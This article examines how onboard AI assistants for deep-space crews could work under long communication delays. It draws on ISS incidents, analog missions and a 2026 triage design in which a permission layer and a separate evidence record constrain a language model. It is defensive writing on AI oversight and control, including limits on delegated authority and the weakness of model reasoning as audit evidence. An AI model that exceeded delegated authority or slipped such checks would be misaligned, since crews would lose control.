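# Designing trustworthy AI assistants for isolated crews far from ground support

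## Why isolated crews cannot count on outside help

An onboard AI assistant is software that monitors a spacecraft or habitat, diagnoses faults, advises the crew and sometimes acts for them. Space agencies are developing such assistants for crews that will travel too far from Earth to rely on mission control, the team of flight controllers and engineers that now watches over every NASA crew. Below, "the ground" means that team or, for a ship or a polar station, whatever outside team supports the crew. An anomaly is any unexpected behaviour of the vehicle or habitat, from a drifting sensor to a failed pump.

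The International Space Station orbits about 400 kilometres up. Its crew can talk to the ground in real time, get spare parts often and return home in a few hours (Glaze, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Why Moon and Mars?*). On missions farther from Earth, communication delays are longer, resupply is less frequent and the trip home takes more time.

### Delay, blackout and distance

The one-way delay is the time a signal takes to travel between crew and ground. Most of it comes from the speed of light, and the rest from relays and computers along the way. Light reaches the Moon in about 1.3 seconds, and Apollo crews waited roughly three seconds for a reply. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue et al., 2024) gives a round trip of 4 to 14 seconds for Artemis, NASA's current programme of lunar flights. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*,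 a NASA laboratory study, assumes somewhat longer delays of 4 to 12 seconds each way and raises the possibility that even these could make real-time support from the ground difficult or infeasible.

At Mars the delay swings with the orbits. In 2003 the two planets came within about 56 million kilometres of each other, the closest encounter on record, and a signal would have crossed in a little over three minutes. With the planets on opposite sides of the Sun it needs about 22. (Glaze and colleagues give a range of 4 to 24 minutes, but the planets are never much more than 400 million kilometres apart, so light alone cannot account for the upper figure.)

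A crew at Mars would spend little time near the low end of the range of communication delays. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated the delay for four possible missions leaving Earth in 2039. A crew on a long stay, waiting for the planets to line up for the flight home, would have a one-way delay of 15 to 21 minutes throughout the stay. On a short stay, the delay would be 17 to 20 minutes. It peaked at 21 or 22 minutes in all four missions. A crew at Mars would therefore wait between half an hour and three quarters of an hour for an answer to a question, even if someone on Earth replied immediately.

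Mars crews can also lose contact with Earth for weeks. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction. The Sun blocks radio signals, and the charged particles around it distort signals that pass close by. The length of the outage depends on the radio band. McBrayer and colleagues calculate that it averages about 12 days if the link fails whenever Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, about 3 days if the limit is 1 degree, and nearly 20 days if it is 3 degrees. Using the 2-degree limit, they found one outage in every mission. It lasted about 13 days on long-stay missions, while the crew was at Mars, and 20 or 21 days on short-stay missions, a couple of months after the crew had left for home. Satellites at Mars can't relay signals during an outage because the Sun blocks them too. A relay spacecraft sharing Earth's orbit, far ahead of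 the planet or far behind it, could send signals around the Sun, but this would add about five minutes each way.

Robotic missions can wait until a solar conjunction ends. Before the conjunction at the end of 2025, the Curiosity team parked the rover in a safe spot and planned to send it nothing from 27 December to 20 January, because commands sent past the Sun may arrive scrambled (Thompson, 2025, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*). Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction* describes how engineers trying to regain contact with NASA's MAVEN orbiter had to put the effort off until mid-January. A crew with a failing air system in those weeks would have had to fix it using only the knowledge on board.

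The crew also cannot count on coming home early or getting spare parts. An abort from the Moon takes a few days. According to Glaze and colleagues, an abort from Mars could take months or prove impossible, and resupply might come only about once every two years. On long-stay missions, the crew waits 300 to 600 days at Mars before the planets' positions allow an efficient departure. Half the crew may also lose contact with the other half. In the plan that McBrayer and colleagues studied, two people land while two stay in orbit. The orbiting ship is in view of a northern landing site for just under eight hours at a time, with gaps of nearly 17 hours unless other satellites fill them.

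Other isolated crews seldom lack all of this help, whereas a Mars crew would be short of both advice and a way out. An Antarctic station can go months without a flight in winter, but its doctor can discuss a patient with a hospital by satellite almost without delay. In 1999 Jerri Nielsen, the physician at the American station at the South Pole, found a lump in her breast during the winter. Specialists advised her remotely and an aircraft dropped medical supplies in July, but she could not leave until October. A submerged submarine has nearly the opposite problem. Sea water blocks ordinary radio, so the crew can receive short, slow messages at very low frequencies but must normally bring an antenna to the surface to ask for anything, which risks revealing the boat's position. In most emergencies, though, the boat can surface, and rescue then takes hours or days.

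### Rehearsing isolation on Earth

No crew has travelled beyond the Moon's vicinity, so researchers learn about distant crews mostly from analog missions, which are simulated missions on Earth in which volunteers live in isolation and confinement. In one that recently ended, four people spent 378 days in a mock Mars habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA’s simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). They had no windows or real-time calls to family and friends (Loggins, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, 2026), and around day 200 they went through a communication blackout (IFLScience, *Simulated Martian Crew Passes 200th Day While Experiencing Loss of Signal*, 2026).

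HERA, the Human Exploration Research Analog, is a smaller habitat at the same centre. Crews of four live there for 45 days and simulate a flight to Mars, a short period in orbit around it and the journey back. NASA groups the missions into campaigns, normally of four identical missions each, so that several crews go through the same conditions (Space Center Houston, *HERA Groundlink*). The conditions deliberately vary between campaigns. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* (Bell, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes one campaign that limited crews to five hours of sleep on weekdays, another that took away privacy, and a third that made crews work more independently of mission control. In the third, the communication delay began on day 8, grew to five minutes each way by day 19, stayed there for nine days and then shrank. Crews carry a realistic workload,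 and the organisers occasionally stage an emergency without warning. Crews also do spacewalks in virtual reality, and screens serve as windows with simulated views of space and Mars (NASA, *Mission Success*, 2024).

The three campaigns that Bell and colleagues studied had 52 participants in only thirteen crews. For questions about how a crew behaves as a group, such as whether it overrules a machine, the sample size is therefore thirteen. A mistake that one crew in twenty would make has about an even chance of not occurring in any of thirteen missions.

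The delays are also short compared with those on a Mars mission. Parisi and colleagues searched two decades of research on delayed communication and found 22 papers with usable experiments. Four of these papers dealt with solving problems under a Mars-like delay, and all four used five minutes each way, though the delay can reach 22 minutes. The difference probably matters, because in many emergencies a crew could wait ten minutes for a reply but not 44.

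Nobody in an analog mission is in danger from the vehicle. Cranford and Turner mention in *Houston, Do You Copy?* that HERA's mission control sits just outside the habitat, and crews have written instructions for real emergencies such as a hurricane. Ellen Ellis, medical officer of the 378-day crew, spoke of "living in captivity of our own free will". A volunteer who follows bad advice about the air supply gets a worse test score but can still breathe. It is hard to tell from such a setting whether real danger would make people check a machine's advice more carefully or accept it faster. Analog missions can show that a problem exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would occur in flight.

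### What an onboard assistant is

If the ground team cannot answer in time, the crew needs some of that team's knowledge on board. NASA's *Human Health and Performance* (2023) calls for onboard tools that let a crew make decisions without immediate help, partly because astronauts will train for years before such a mission and forget some of what they learned.

Older assistants follow rules that engineers write in advance, such as sounding an alarm if cabin pressure falls below a certain value or turning on a lamp when someone says a certain phrase. These systems are predictable, but they cannot help in situations the rules don't cover. Newer assistants use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary words. On its own, a language model may produce a fluent but false answer, so designers connect it to a store of documents, a technique called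 retrieval-augmented generation. The software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages in the manuals whose numbers are closest, and passes them to the model, which bases its answer on them. This makes the model less likely to invent an answer, but the software may still find the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one.

The assistants so far are a mixed group. Most of those below appear in a survey of earlier work by Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*:

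- CIMON, a voice assistant that reached the space station in 2018, and its successor CIMON 2
- Amazon's Alexa, which flew on the uncrewed Artemis I mission as a demonstration
- METIS, for ground controllers, and CORE, for crews on long missions, both of which search documents and structured stores of facts
- AMAIA, formerly AI4U, from the French space agency CNES
- Daphne-AT, which helps crews diagnose anomalies, and CMO-DA, a medical assistant

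*AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes AMAIA, an assistant that combines the older approach of fixed commands with the newer one of language models. A small program first compares each request with a fixed set of commands. If it finds a match with enough confidence ("turn on the light in the greenhouse"), it carries out the command in about a fifth of a second. Anything else goes to a language model, which chooses a tool, checks the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. Looking up a procedure takes six to eight seconds, and a task with several steps takes up to twelve. Six people used AMAIA for a month at the Mars Desert Research Station, an analog site in Utah, with outside contact limited to a short daily window, and they liked it. But their approval is weak evidence of how often the answers were right, because the developers have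 so far measured mainly speed and left accuracy and the rate of successful tasks to later trials.

AMAIA runs all its essential functions on a computer inside the habitat, which Baron and colleagues treat as a fixed requirement. CIMON depended on a connection to Earth, which is tolerable on the space station. At Mars, every exchange with a model on Earth would take at least half an hour, and during conjunction none would be possible. The astronauts and specialists whom Bensch and colleagues interviewed also insisted that an assistant work offline, though one engineer wondered how to fit the necessary computing and power into a spacesuit. Working offline also limits what an assistant can do. AMAIA runs a compressed model on a single graphics card, a far smaller system than those companies run in data centres.

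"Assistant" covers software that does very different things. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) helps to separate them by distinguishing four stages at which a machine can take over work from a person. These stages could apply, for example, when carbon dioxide is building up in a cabin.

1. Gathering information: the machine reads the sensors and brings the rising value to the crew's attention.
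2. Analysing it: the machine works out that the level will become unsafe in three hours and that a blocked filter is the likely cause.
3. Choosing: the machine recommends, or settles on, switching to the spare air scrubber.
4. Acting: the machine makes the switch.

The degree of automation can vary separately at each stage, from none to complete. A designer may fully automate data gathering and still leave every action to a person. AMAIA already works at several stages, since it can read a carbon dioxide sensor, compare a water recycler's performance with its manual, and turn off a pump. The harm an error can do depends on the stage. A wrong action changes the cabin before anyone can review it, whereas a person still has to accept a wrong diagnosis before anything changes, although someone who sees only the machine's conclusion may have no way of noticing the mistake.

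Because ground support may be half an hour away or out of contact, a crew needs answers to five questions before it leaves. Which actions may the assistant take without asking anyone? If the crew and the assistant give conflicting commands, whose take priority? Who can switch the assistant off once the crew's air and power depend on it? How will the crew know what the assistant is doing at any given moment? How far should they believe what it tells them, especially when they cannot check?

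## What mission control does and what a delay takes away

Mission control in Houston sends most of the commands that run the space station, reads its telemetry (the stream of measurements it sends down) and guides astronauts through repairs while watching them on video. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counts about 70 flight controllers over three daily shifts, and more than 30 engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, a second team that investigates faults. Between them they have about 660 years of experience at their consoles.

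### Approval, intervention and review

Supervision means watching a person's or machine's work with the power to change it. Monitoring means watching without that power, and commanding means doing the work oneself, as when a controller opens a valve on the station by radio. A supervisor can step in at three points. Approval comes before an action, when an astronaut or a program proposes it and waits for permission. Intervention comes during the action, when the supervisor stops or corrects it. Review comes afterwards, when the supervisor examines what happened and changes what happens next time.

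A delay damages intervention most, because a correction has to arrive before the action ends. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues found small examples in the Apollo transcripts for *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*. As two astronauts packed up after the first Apollo 16 moonwalk, controllers noticed loose straps on one man's tool harness and told the other to get them down before they snagged. Later they stopped the crew from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin. Both warnings arrived in time because a reply took about three seconds. With a six-second delay each way, the astronauts would hear a warning at least twelve seconds after the mistake, when the dust might already be inside.

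A delay disrupts approval less. If permission arrives late, the action starts late, which does no harm as long as the vehicle can safely wait. A delay hardly affects review, but reviewers can't undo the mistakes they find.

In an emergency, ground controllers often mix approval and intervention so closely that even a short delay would disrupt both. After the explosion on Apollo 13, controllers believed one of the ship's fuel cells had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar module, their lifeboat, and save the navigation data from the command module's computer. The data transfer alone normally took about 20 minutes. Mission control cut steps from the procedures as the crew carried them out, while a single controller answered three astronauts doing three different jobs. Parisi and colleagues think a reply time of 5 to 14 seconds, the range they expect on the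 Moon, could have made this exchange break down.

Crews still depend on this kind of help. Wu, in *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, recounts how Boeing's Starliner capsule lost one thruster after another as it approached the station in June 2024, until the astronaut flying it by hand could no longer fully control it. Controllers analysed the failures as they happened and recovered all but one of the five thrusters, and the capsule docked. Wu also charts how the ground's role would shrink as replies took longer:

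| Time for a reply | What moves to the crew | What the ground still provides |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 seconds | Very little | Nearly full command of the vehicle |
| About 3 seconds | Piloting | Oversight, help with decisions, problem-solving |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex tasks without live guidance, such as repairs on a spacewalk | Help with decisions, problem-solving |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Urgent decisions, such as restarting a failed system | Problem-solving |
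| About 10 minutes | Running the vehicle, including tracing unexplained faults | Analysis and strategy |

These thresholds are estimates, which Wu's colleagues made by studying past incidents and identifying when a slower reply would have come too late. Even so, a Mars crew would be well within the bottom row for most of the mission.

### Cooling Loop A

Two loops of liquid ammonia carry heat from the station's equipment to radiators outside. On 11 December 2013, the pump in one of them, Cooling Loop A, shut itself down because the ammonia had become too cold. About half the station's equipment was at risk of overheating, and the other loop could not carry the whole load. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues reconstructed what ground teams did next in *Extreme Problem Solving II*.

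As soon as the alarms sounded, the controller in charge of cooling began working out why the pump had stopped, while colleagues in other specialities checked how the loss of cooling would affect their systems. Mission control told the crew to carry on with the day's work. Within minutes it had started a procedure to recover the pump, which it had limited time to complete. Other controllers decided which equipment to move to backup cooling and which to switch off.

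After half an hour they realised that the loop was still colder than it should have been, even though they had commanded a valve to make all the ammonia bypass the radiators. They began testing the valve by remote command. Meanwhile, the Mission Evaluation Room went through the valve's history and manufacturing records, which existed only on the ground. The crew helped switch equipment off after finishing their normal tasks.

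A lasting repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work. Ground controllers tried several ways to work around the valve by command, but astronauts eventually had to go outside and replace the pump module. During that time, a failure in the second loop would have left the station with no cooling.

### The same failure on the way to Mars

Parisi and colleagues then considered the same event on a ship on its way to Mars, with a one-way delay of 20 minutes. Houston would learn of the first alarm 20 minutes after it sounded. If the controllers again needed half an hour of readings to notice that the loop was still too cold, they would notice at minute 50, and a command sent immediately would arrive at minute 70. In practice they would not send one, because the ground refuses to "command in the blind", which means changing the state of a vehicle based on old readings and without a quick way to see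 the effect. By minute 70 the pump might have stopped again, or an astronaut might be working on it.

The four crew members would therefore have to respond alone. More than 30 alarms from several systems would sound in the first half hour, and the crew would have to work out what had failed. In the *Effects of Communication Delay* version of the replay, two astronauts restart the pump, one carrying out the steps and the other checking, as controllers do now. The other two decide which equipment to cool and which to switch off. That leaves nobody free to find out why the loop is still cold or to write to Earth.

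After the restart, the crew could easily see the pump running and assume that the loop was safe. Equipment overheats with the pump off, but running the pump with the valve jammed could freeze the heat exchanger, where the ammonia takes up heat from the cabin's cooling water. A frozen exchanger can rupture and let toxic ammonia into the cabin. In 2015, an alarm for such a leak sent the station's crew into shelter. To catch the problem, the crew would have to suspect the valve without the records that the engineers in Houston had.

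More experience per person would not make up for having a smaller team. *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* (Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, 2022) quotes a NASA training expert who compares four people with 25 years each at four consoles with ten people who have 10 years each at ten consoles. Both teams have 100 years of experience in total, but the smaller one cannot replace the larger because each console requires different knowledge.

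The replay is a desk exercise and does not show that a crew of four would fail. Parisi and colleagues call their timeline optimistic because the crew finds the faulty valve and restarts the pump in time. But they also gave the Mars ship the station's cooling system and alarms. Engineers could fit a new ship with better valve sensors, or with software that traces 30 alarms to one cause. NASA has already asked American companies what they could offer, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*.

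### The deadline rule

Whether the ground can step in depends on a simple sum. Let *d* be the one-way delay, *w* the time the ground needs to understand the problem and decide what to do, and *T* the deadline, counted from the first sign of trouble in the telemetry. The ground can intervene only if

2*d* + *w* < *T*

Suppose a crew has 60 minutes to restore a cooling system and the ground needs 30 minutes of work, about as long as it took to notice the cold loop in 2013. The ground's answer arrives after 40 minutes if the one-way delay is 5 minutes, but after 70 minutes, too late, if the delay is 20. The longest delay that still meets the deadline is 15 minutes. On the long stays at Mars that McBrayer and colleagues calculated, the delay never falls below that, so the ground would miss this deadline throughout the stay.

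Buckland and colleagues make a similar calculation, allowing 20 minutes for the data to reach Earth, 15 to work on the problem and 20 for the answer to return. The crew would receive advice based on data nearly an hour old.

The rule also applies to approval, since a request has to travel to Earth and the permission has to travel back. The delay is especially a problem with an AI assistant, because a program that can close a valve in one second will have finished 20 minutes before anyone on Earth sees it begin.

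Real cases leave less time than the formula suggests, because the crew must also carry out the advice within the same 60 minutes. Every follow-up question adds another 2*d. The Apollo 13 crew checked one instruction after another with Houston within a few minutes. At a delay of 20 minutes, four such exchanges would take two hours and 40 minutes.

*T* itself is usually a guess. Vera lists how long a fault will take to have an effect, and what the next worst outcome would be, among the judgements that flight controllers make. An onboard assistant could estimate these too, but if its estimate of *T* were too long, the crew would wait for advice that came too late. If it were too short, they would act on a hunch when they could have waited for the experts' answer.

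Some emergencies leave too little time for any ground team to help, as when a cargo ship struck the Mir station in 1997. Crews train for familiar emergencies and can start responding without asking. A slow leak or a drifting sensor can wait for a reply from Earth. Cooling Loop A was one of the harder cases in between. Wu and Vera (2019), in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, describe these as cases where a critical system malfunctions, no established response fits, and nobody knows how bad things will get if the crew waits.

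### How often a crew would need an urgent answer

Such faults are common. Buckland and colleagues counted 362 anomalies in the mission reports of Apollo 7 to 17, and 35 problems that needed urgent diagnosis, or about three per mission. For the space station, Wu reports 33 incidents that needed urgent diagnosis, or 1.7 a year. The station has also had 660 alarms, about 29 a year, of a class that calls for immediate action to prevent injury, death or damage.

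At the station's rate, a three-year Mars mission would have about five urgent faults. The Apollo rate was dozens of times higher per day, because those flights lasted only six to thirteen days. Crews and engineers have had more than two decades to find the station's weak points, so a new Mars ship might start with a rate closer to Apollo's that falls later. Five is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Both counts depend on experts' judgments, made after the fact, about which problems had been urgent.

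NASA tracks this danger as one of about 30 official risks to its crews. Until recently it called it the risk of inadequate "human-systems integration architecture", a term for how crew, ground and machines communicate and share the work. *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* uses a newer name but describes the same concern. Without today's level of ground support, a crew may fail to respond adequately to a critical malfunction that nobody foresaw, or fail to carry out a procedure on which its safety depends.

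NASA scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and consequence. Buckland and colleagues report that this risk scores 5 for likelihood on every type of mission, including those in Earth orbit. The consequence score rises from 2 in Earth orbit to 3 on the lunar surface, 4 for a preparatory Mars mission of under a year, and 5 for a landing on Mars. NASA accepts the risk in Earth orbit but requires mitigation for missions to the lunar surface and Mars.

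The scores are based largely on expert judgement. Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture*, acknowledge that nobody had systematically measured how performance changes as ground support shrinks. Much of their evidence comes from accident reports, case studies and aviation. Buckland and colleagues also warn against relying on any single remedy, and argue that a crew will need progress in all four: more reliable engineering, artificial intelligence, delayed advice from Earth and extra training.

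### Experiments with artificial delays

Few experiments on delayed communication resemble the Cooling Loop A failure. In *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*, Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 experiments and found 15 that were both relevant to spaceflight and focused on the effects of delay. Only two of these used delays as short as the one between Earth and the Moon.

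The most realistic setting was the International Space Station. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes how three astronauts and 18 people on the ground carried out ten tasks, four of them with a delay of 50 seconds each way. NASA's operations managers suggested 50 seconds as a delay that would not endanger the station. According to Karasinski and colleagues' summary, participants reported lower well-being, poorer communication, stress and frustration in the delayed tasks.

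This experiment probably understates the problem. The tasks done under the delay included weekly cleaning and loading rubbish into a cargo ship, and the astronauts said afterwards that they would have liked more tasks that were complex, urgent or required frequent communication. The experiment also delayed only conversation. Telemetry still reached the ground immediately, so controllers could see trouble on the station as it happened, which they could not do for a crew at Mars.

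In 2012 NASA tested longer delays with experienced astronauts and flight controllers in a mock habitat in Houston. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, compares one-way delays of 50 and 300 seconds. Crews of four worked through a two-hour schedule of 12 activities with support from eight controllers. In some runs a valve stuck open after half an hour and a power converter failed 45 minutes later. In others a crew member fell ill. The crews first used the station's methods, with voice contact and procedures in static documents. They then repeated the exercise with text messages and on-screen procedures that showed crew and controllers the current step. They also had a program that traced electrical faults to their likely cause and recommended what to do.

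With the old methods, the crews' average workload rating rose from 3.25 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale as the delay grew from 50 to 300 seconds, but with the new tools it did not rise. Crews finished only about one fewer activity at the longer delay. One participant said that the diagnostic program had recommended a procedure, "which the ground later confirmed but I had already completed the procedure", so the ground's approval could serve only as a review.

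Every crew used the old methods first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but practice alone would not obviously explain why the extra workload at the longer delay disappeared. Participants rated the simulation's realism at 3.1 out of 5, mainly because the habitat was much simpler than a spacecraft. They nearly always had attention to spare, and Frank and colleagues think they used it to finish their tasks despite the delay. On a busier ship, the delay might have caused crews to fail tasks instead of tiring them.

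Delay also affects the supervisors. In *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, Diamond, Leon and de León (2025) tested mission controllers with a 20-minute delay each way during a 21-day analog mission. The controllers completed every task in real time, but with the delay they left about 17 per cent of tasks incomplete, and a third of the tasks in which something had gone wrong. They made errors on six record forms under delay, compared with one in real time. The study was small and exploratory, but if the result holds up, it is a problem for anyone relying on review, because reviewers work from those records.

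Some results are more encouraging for a distant crew. In one laboratory study that Karasinski and colleagues list, teams took longer to repair failures under delay, but teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs. In field tests of simulated Mars excursions, the support team behaved more frantically with a five-minute delay than with a longer one, apparently because at five minutes it still hoped to influence what the astronauts were doing. Crews in HERA ignored outdated messages. A ground team may do better if it stops trying to intervene and concentrates on work that will still be useful after the delay.

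### Letting the crew run a system

NASA has also tried handing over parts of the real station to its crew. Over seven months, astronauts managed two systems that the ground normally looks after: an analyser that checks the drinking water for organic carbon, and the crew's 23 laptops. Frank, Iverson and colleagues report in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station* that crews did this 22 times. With advice from onboard software, the astronauts judged whether the equipment was working properly, decided what to do if it was not, and recommended when the analyser should next run or have maintenance.

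The software checked the analyser for faults in two ways. One program learned from 46 earlier runs what normal readings looked like and flagged anything unusual. Another used a model of the analyser's parts to find a fault that would explain the readings. For example, if two pressure sensors gave odd values, the cause could be either an underfilled sample bag or a closed hose valve. If another valve's position ruled out the bag, the program reported the hose valve as the fault.

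Crew and software together managed the analyser correctly 88 per cent of the time, judged against what the ground knew to be right. The laptops had no such reference answers. About one case in eight was wrong, which a crew can tolerate in a machine that takes three hours over a test and runs once or twice a week. The ground could correct an error before it did any harm, and it kept control of the official schedule throughout. *Utilization of the International Space Station for Crew Autonomous Scheduling Test (CAST)* (2018) describes a trial in which station astronauts planned their own working days. Neither trial tested a crew against a fast, unfamiliar failure that spreads from one system to another.

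### What the ground can still do late

Vera writes that NASA intends onboard systems to automate as much as they safely can, the crew to solve problems flexibly, and the ground to manage everything that is not urgent. The ground would still have a lot to do, but it would have to do much of that work before anything goes wrong.

Mission control can set limits in advance. Instead of approving each action by radio, controllers can approve a class of actions before departure or during a quiet week, such as switching off a named list of equipment whenever a cooling loop fails. Controllers still give approval, but they do it when nobody is in a hurry. This works only for situations that someone has foreseen, which may not include a jammed valve behind a running pump.

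Mission control can also audit what the crew and the software have done. In the water analyser trial, for example, the onboard software recorded how the crew used it and sent consolidated logs to Earth at 08:00, 12:00 and 16:00 GMT. A record of a mistake made just after the 16:00 transmission would not have reached Earth until 16 hours later. A 20-minute signal delay adds little to a gap that long, so a Mars mission could improve its audits more by sending logs often than by any improvement to the radio link.

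A useful log for an assistant would record the readings the assistant had at the time, the options it considered, the commands it sent and their measured effects. A language model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence for audits, because newer models can solve more hard problems without writing out the steps.

Finally, the ground can send corrections. In the analyser trial, controllers could change the software's alert thresholds. The software applied the new settings the next time it ran but did not recheck old results, so anyone who corrected a bad threshold also had to look for earlier errors it had caused. A correction sent to Mars would also reach a vehicle that had changed since the ground's latest data was sent. The ground could attach a condition, such as "only if the pump is still running", for the crew or the software to check when the correction arrives.

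During a solar conjunction, all of this stops. An assistant would keep running with the settings it had when contact ended, and nobody on Earth could read its logs.

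## What the assistant may do without asking

One of those settings is the list of actions that the assistant may take without asking anyone, known as its delegated authority. This authority belongs to the crew's commander or the ground, who lend it to the software and can narrow it or take it back. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous system as one that "achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority" while operating independently of outside control.

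Capability is what the assistant could do if nothing stopped it. An assistant on the ship's network might be capable of opening every valve but have no authority to open any of them. A designer can also mistakenly grant authority that the assistant lacks the skill to use. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* tested language models on more than 600 tasks drawn from NASA spacewalks. The models were good at finding the right procedure but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. Based on those results, a designer could authorize an assistant to look up and display procedures long before letting it act alone on an unfamiliar fault, where a distant crew would most want help.

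People remain responsible for the result when they delegate authority. If a commander lets the assistant switch off heaters and it switches off the wrong one, the commander and the engineers who approved the list still have to answer for it. A workable rule is that a named person must have approved every action, or the class it belongs to, either beforehand or on the spot. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) opens with a stricter rule from a 1979 IBM training manual: "A computer can never be held accountable", and so must never make a management decision. Taken literally, that rule would prevent a smoke detector from turning off a fan.

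Anderson also surveyed people who might have to live with such a system. Of 123 people invited, 25 replied, most of them astronauts or veterans of analog missions. None wanted fully autonomous decision-making. They would accept some risk from AI in scientific experiments but very little in life support or navigation. The preference is clear, though the sample is small and the questions were hypothetical. But some life-support actions can't wait for permission, and the space station's software already takes them.

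### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

A ruptured heat exchanger, also the danger in the Cooling Loop A failure, can let ammonia into the cabin. *Impacts of an Ammonia Leak on the Cabin Atmosphere*, by Duchesne, Sweterlitsch and colleagues, lists a toxic release as one of the station's three major emergencies.

Early one morning in Houston, a red alarm indicated a toxic atmosphere and an ammonia leak in Node 2, a module in the space station's US segment. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* includes an excerpt in which the station's flight directors describe the response. Software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between all the modules. Engineers had approved these actions long before, so the software did not wait for anyone's approval. Automatic, pre-approved actions that put equipment into a protected state are called safing.

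The crew followed a memorised response. They went to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, closed the hatch behind them, measured the air and found no ammonia. Meanwhile, controllers searched their data for other signs of a real leak and found none.

It still took most of the day to settle the matter. *Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station* (2015) reports that controllers briefly let the six astronauts back from shelter, then sent them away again when the cabin pressure rose. Controllers powered down equipment in the US segment as a precaution, and one of the two outer cooling loops was out of action until at least the next day.

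The fault was in a multiplexer/demultiplexer, a unit that relays readings between the station's equipment and its computers. The station's programme manager, Michael Suffredini, told NASA Television that a card inside it had probably failed, SpaceNews reported. Switching the unit off and on again returned the readings to normal. Nine or ten hours after the alarm (NASA's accounts differ), the crew went back in wearing masks and tested the air. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) records no sign of ammonia.

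The software was right to close the vents, even though it acted on a false reading. The false alarm lost the crew a day's work, but a slow response to a real leak could have killed someone. Engineers could compare these outcomes years in advance, which makes closing the vents a good candidate for delegated authority. Deciding when to go back was much harder, and the crew had many specialists to help.

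A crew on the way to Mars could still get some of that help. Once everyone is in a safe place, the crew may have hours to decide, so even a 40-minute exchange with Earth could be useful. But the ship may not have a second segment with its own air and controls, and during a solar conjunction the crew would have to decide alone.

### A design built around the alarm

In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) imagined the 2015 alarm occurring on a ship bound for Mars and designed an assistant to help the crew find out whether the leak was real.

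The design separates information-gathering actions from operational actions. Information-gathering actions include asking the crew a question, requesting data and sending a robot to look. Operational actions change the vehicle's configuration or commit the crew to something consequential. The language model can choose information-gathering actions from a fixed catalogue, but it can't carry out operational actions itself.

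The language model also doesn't keep the official record of the ship's state. It talks to the crew and proposes the next step, while a separate program stores the original alarm, the possible explanations and the evidence for each. The record includes the source, time, place and quality of every piece of evidence, and programs can add to the log of decisions but not rewrite it. The record is separate because a language model works from the text it is given and can later treat an early guess as fact. The record also distinguishes three situations that are easy to confuse in conversation: nobody has measured the ammonia, a measurement failed, or a measurement found none. Another program ranks the explanations, so the model can't raise its own confidence by arguing well.

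Every request then goes through a permission layer, software that checks whether the request is in the right form, whether the program making it has permission, whether conditions on the ship allow it, and whether a person must confirm it. If an astronaut approves an operational action, a conventional program carries out its fixed steps. But pre-approved safing can run immediately, without waiting for the language model or the crew.

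In the ammonia scenario, permission comes from a different place at different points:

| Step | What happens | Who permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Safing | Software closes off the affected ventilation | Engineers, in advance |
| Questions | The assistant asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or strange noises | The permission layer, from the fixed catalogue |
| Inspection | A flying robot already inside the closed module takes pictures and measures temperature and ammonia | The permission layer, after checking the request |
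| Diagnosis | The robot finds no ammonia, the data unit's own diagnostics look inconsistent, and a false reading becomes the leading explanation | Nobody needs to, since nothing on the ship changes |
| Reset | A conventional program switches the data unit off and on | The crew |
| Return | The crew reopens the module after a separate measurement of the cabin air | The crew |

The module stays closed even after the evidence starts to favour a false alarm. If a robot finds no ammonia beside one heat exchanger, the rest of the cabin may still be unsafe. Even if the chance of a real leak had fallen to one in a hundred, few crews would open the hatch to avoid losing an afternoon of work.

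Some actions both gather information and operate the ship, so the table's line between the two is not exact. In 2015, controllers started an internal cooling pump to help check that no ammonia had leaked, and resetting the data unit was both a test and a repair. Lopez-Francos and colleagues treat the reset as operational and require the crew's approval. That seems right, but it means the assistant can't run some of the most informative tests alone. Gathering information can also hinder the crew, because questions take up their attention and a robot in the wrong place can block a hatch.

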